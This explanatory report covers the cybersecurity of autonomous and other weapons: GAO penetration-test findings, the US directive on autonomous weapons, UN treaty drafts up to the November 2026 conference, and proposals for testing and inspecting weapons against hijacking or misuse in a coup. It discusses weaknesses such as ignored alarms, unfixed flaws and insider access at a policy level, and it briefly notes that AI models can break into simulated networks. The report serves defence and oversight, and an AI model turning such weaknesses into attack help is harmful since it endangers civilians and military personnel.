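The operators often didn't notice the attacks. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". One weapon's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but the operators ignored it because it was always red. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

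Several of the defences described earlier only work if someone notices an intrusion. A controller can't cancel a stolen key without knowing about the theft. Updating one group of drones first and waiting a few days before updating the rest doesn't help if nobody reads the logs. In several of the tests, the logs recorded what the testers did, but no operator read them.

Programmes did not always fix the flaws that testers found. One had fixed only 1 of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. The programme's officials blamed the contractor, saying they had worked out a solution but that for some reason nobody had put it in place.

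### How much the tests show

GAO looked at major programmes, which it defines as those expected to cost more than $480 million to develop or $2.79 billion to buy. These include aircraft, ships and satellites. GAO doesn't name the weapons or single out autonomous ones. A cheap attack drone might never reach either threshold, and its makers would probably spend less on security.

The published examples involve terminals, data and shutdowns, and none describes a test team firing a weapon or sending one to a new target. They are strong evidence that an intruder could get deep into the computers of expensive weapons, but weaker evidence that the intruder could then use those weapons in an attack.

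One system satisfactorily kept out remote attackers but not insiders or near-siders (attackers who can get physically close to it). That might be acceptable for a weapon on a guarded base if the only concern is a foreign hacker. It is much less reassuring against a coup, because the most likely plotters are senior officials and executives who already have some access or can get it.

The tests may make the weapons look worse than they were when they entered service, because programmes could fix flaws before then. Some officials also complained that the testers received information and access that an enemy wouldn't have. The test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected this complaint. They said that an enemy doesn't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information helps testers imitate a more capable attacker. One Pentagon test official also thought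 that the time needed to guess a password is a poor measure of security, because an enemy with months available doesn't care whether it takes hours or days.

The tests' other limits make the weapons look more secure than they were. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Attackers working full time for six months would have about 25 times as long. One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers weren't allowed to attack, and none of the tests covered counterfeit parts. The tests therefore provide little evidence about attacks through suppliers.

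The second set of limits probably matters more. Testers with little time look for the easiest way in and don't list all the others, so fixing what they found could leave many flaws in place. GAO concluded that the flaws the Pentagon knew about were likely a fraction of the total.

Many programme officials nevertheless believed their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons nobody had tested. They pointed GAO's auditors to the security controls they had installed. But testers had routinely defeated badly configured controls, and officials told GAO that the results of attempted break-ins are a better guide to security than paperwork. An army can likewise comply on paper with many of the rules discussed below without making its weapons secure.

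### What has changed since 2018

The Pentagon had already begun tightening its policies. A 2014 memorandum required operational tests of major weapons to treat cyberattacks as rigorously as other threats, and a 2017 instruction made cybersecurity a requirement for every programme. Because weapons take years to develop, the tests up to 2017 mostly reflected earlier practice. CyberScoop's *GAO report shows how easy it is to hack DOD weapon systems* quotes James Langevin, a congressman on the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that the department had made progress but "not moved fast enough". Congress had therefore ordered the department to assess its weapons for vulnerabilities.

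In a 2021 follow-up, the accountability office found that programmes were testing more during development and had better access to experts. But three of the five programme contracts it examined contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. If a contract doesn't mention security, the government has little basis for rejecting a weapon that fails a security test, and may have to pay the supplier extra to fix it.

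In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its staff by about half. The office oversees the tests that the armed services run, and it reported in 2017 that those tests consistently found mission-critical flaws. The services can still test their own weapons, but fewer people outside the services now check whether the tests are hard enough.

According to CyberScoop, GAO auditors wrote in 2018 that the Pentagon probably had "an entire generation of systems" designed without adequate attention to cybersecurity. Weapons often stay in service for decades, and new policies don't fix the security of those already built.

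Attackers have improved faster than most weapons can be upgraded. The tests GAO reviewed mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill, which was a modest standard even then. It is a poor one now that AI models can break into simulated networks without human help, although the networks in tests published up to July 2026 had no human defenders. A weapon that passed such a test in 2017 should be tested again.

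There are fewer public test results for drones. The most informative probably still come from HACMS. They show that engineers can build a much more secure drone, but not how many armies have done so.

### The American directive

The main American rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced in 2023. The 2012 version required weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The current version requires safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity suited to the possible consequences of an unintended attack or unauthorised interference. It also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, and further testing after software changes.

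Matching protection to consequences makes sense, because a drone with a small warhead doesn't need the same safeguards as a long-range missile. But the directive doesn't say how much protection is appropriate, and for details it refers to the Pentagon's general cybersecurity policy, which covers office computers as well as weapons. The tests up to 2017 showed that a programme could install every required control and still be easy to break into.

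It's also unclear how well a rule based on consequences applies to a whole fleet. One small drone can't do much harm, so a programme office might conclude that modest security is enough. But if 10,000 such drones share a flaw, all 10,000 could be lost. An assessor should judge security by the largest number of weapons that one intrusion could reach.

The directive is a department policy rather than a law, so the department's leaders can change it. It also lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review of some weapons when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers. The group also notes that the directive doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone operations. These gaps matter more for preventing a coup than for ordinary safety, because some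 of the people who would need to be restrained can suspend or rewrite the directive.

The directive may soon change. In July 2026 Just Security reported that the president had ordered the Pentagon, in a memorandum, to review and update it within 90 days, so the deadline is October at the latest. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. Congress might also set its own rules. A Senate panel has approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but its approval doesn't make them law.

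### United Nations principles and drafts

Most international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2019 its members adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one principle, countries that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", as well as the risk that terrorists will get hold of the weapons.

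The principle covers the right dangers, but it isn't binding, and a government can follow it by considering a safeguard and then deciding against it. An inspector could ask for a written risk assessment but couldn't reject a weapon for being easy to hack.

A group of government experts then spent three years drafting more detailed rules. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), doesn't mention hacking, spoofing or cybersecurity, but several of its provisions would limit the damage from a hijacking. Under the draft, countries should restrict the types of target a weapon may attack, where and how long it may operate, and how many attacks it may make. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself.

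Another provision in the draft says countries should ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its mission parameters "without human intervention". It seems intended for a weapon that learns during a mission and starts doing something its commander didn't intend. The wording nearly covers takeover too, but a hacker who redraws the target area is also a human intervening. The draft separately requires a responsible chain of command, which would exclude a hijacker, but it doesn't require the weapon to check whether an order came from someone in that chain. Requiring an authenticated order from an authorised person would close the gap.

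The next draft, from July 2026, covered testing in more detail. It called for tests in realistic and variable conditions and required weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A predictable weapon may still be insecure, since it may respond to forged orders as predictably as genuine ones. Traceability could help more, because if a weapon keeps a tamper-proof record of who signed each order, investigators can find out afterwards which key started an attack.

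The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted two further rules, one banning autonomous weapons that target people and another limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It argued that weapons designed to attack people might spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. The same rules would make a fleet less useful for a coup, because a weapon that recognises only tanks and radars is hard to use against a crowd. An intruder might still replace the recognition model, so the rules would work best with signed updates.

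The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, later told a preparatory meeting that the report covered a definition, human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He didn't mention hacking, although measures to reduce risk could include security. The day before the adoption, Armenia said it regretted that the revised draft didn't deal with the transfer of such weapons or their diversion to other users, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

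According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told the group that the definition depends on what a system can do, not the purpose for which it was designed. This matters for security because some drones can carry out a whole attack on their own and need a person's approval only because the army has chosen to require it. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, whose operators make the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. A hijacker wouldn't follow the army's policy, so a security tester should treat such a drone as autonomous unless something an intruder can't change enforces the approval requirement.

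### The November 2026 conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. The conference instead agreed on 21 November to spend two more years working on a possible accord (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Stanciuc says in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States for opposing stronger language.

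The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it favorably or unfavorably. Austria had warned in September that another mandate just for discussion would not settle the remaining disagreements. The delay leaves time to add a requirement for command authentication, which should be less controversial than limits on targets because even governments that want few restrictions on their weapons have a reason to keep enemies from commanding them.

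Such an agreement might still do little to prevent a coup. The treaty covers armed conflicts but not riots and other isolated violence, so a president who used autonomous weapons to clear protesters from a square could argue that it didn't apply. Human rights law would still apply, and the ICRC notes that this law permits force only when absolutely necessary. But it restricts what the president may do and sets no technical standard for the weapons.

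### Russia, China and Europe

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control over its weapons. Under that approach, a foreign inspector would have no common standard to apply. China told the same meeting that it supports the continuous development of rules, but it gave no details. In 2022 it had proposed that an autonomous weapon is acceptable only if people can suspend it at any time. A tester could check this by trying to stop a weapon while jamming its radio, and a drone without a receiver would fail. Both countries were stating diplomatic positions, not requirements for their own armed forces.

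The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, and its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, excludes those made exclusively for defence. A home security camera may therefore face stricter EU security rules than an armed drone. National governments can set their own requirements for weapons, and some may be strict, but outsiders can't easily tell.

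An EU rule bars the European Defence Fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control. Officials can check this before they fund a project, so the rule has more force than a general principle. But a design that gives its lawful operators control can still let a hacker take it from them.

### Requirements that a tester could check

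A tester needs to know what counts as failure. The table shows how a tester could use each of the main requirements and what it still lacks.

| Requirement | What a tester could check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Consider safeguards against hacking (2019 UN principle) | Whether a written assessment exists | Any minimum level of protection |
| Appropriate cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms (US directive) | Whether known kinds of attack succeed | A definition of "appropriate" |
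| Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt (US directive) | Whether a skilled team tried to break in | The time, skill and access the team must have |
| Limits on area, time and number of attacks (UN draft, 2025) | Whether the weapon stops at each limit | A requirement that the limits hold against an intruder |
| Timely deactivation (UN draft, 2025) | How long the weapon takes to stop | A maximum time, and whether it applies under jamming |
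| No significant change of mission without a human (UN draft, 2025) | Whether the weapon can change its own mission | A requirement that the human be authorised |

In September the chair made "material" the standard term throughout the report because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous. A tester would still have to decide whether moving a target area by 500 metres is a material change.

A stricter rule could borrow the conditions of the HACMS tests. It could require, for example, that a team with six weeks, the source code and full control of the camera computer be unable to make the weapon accept an unsigned order or arm outside its permitted area. A failure would be clear, but a pass would be weaker evidence because another team might succeed. The rule should therefore also require a proof that the small part of the software that checks orders and releases the weapon works correctly.

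The rule would also need to cover authorisation. A tester could send the weapon an order to attack a large area that carries only one valid signature when the army's rules require three, and confirm that the weapon rejects it. None of the requirements in the table includes this test, even though it is the most direct way to check that a commander can't act alone.

### Verifying secret designs

An army has good reason to keep its weapons' software secret, since an enemy could search the code for flaws. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check that the safeguards exist.

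The army's testers have the best access, but they work for the people they may need to restrain. The Pentagon's test office reports to the secretary of defense, who was able to cut its staff. A test office that reports to the legislature would be harder for a president or minister to silence.

The 2018 review shows that legislators can oversee secret weapons without exposing them. GAO's auditors read the test reports, published their findings without naming any weapon and planned to give Congress the details in a classified briefing. But they depended on the tests the Pentagon had chosen to run. A legislature that wanted better evidence could employ its own testers with security clearances and let them pick which weapons to examine.

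Random selection would also help catch a maker or commander who had altered only some of the weapons. Suppose plotters have changed the software in 200 of an army's 10,000 drones. If inspectors check 100 drones at random, they have about an 87% chance of picking at least one of the altered ones. If the plotters have changed only 20 drones, the chance falls to about 18%. Inspectors should therefore check a much larger share of the weapons near the capital, where a small number could decide a coup. The method works only if inspectors can recognise altered software, for example by comparing its fingerprint with a public log of updates.

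Checking another country's weapons is much harder. The GGE on LAWS draft only encouraged countries to share how they conduct legal reviews, and it allowed them to withhold information to protect national security or commercial secrets. Before the final report was adopted, Turkey said that nothing in it should be read as requiring countries to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Other governments with advanced weapons would probably object to sharing these too.

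Foreign inspectors could watch a weapon reject an unsigned order and stop at the edge of its permitted area, without needing to see its code. But they would learn only about the software in that weapon on that day, and its owner could load a different version after they left. This is less of a problem for inspectors who count missiles, because building more missiles takes time and leaves traces that a satellite may detect.

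A realistic agreement might therefore ask each country to run independent tests at home and publish a few facts about them, such as how many types of weapon the testers examined, how long they had, who appointed them, and what share of the serious flaws the army fixed within a year. An enemy would learn little from these facts, especially if the army published them after a delay. A government could lie about them, but its legislature could compare the published figures with what inspectors had seen.
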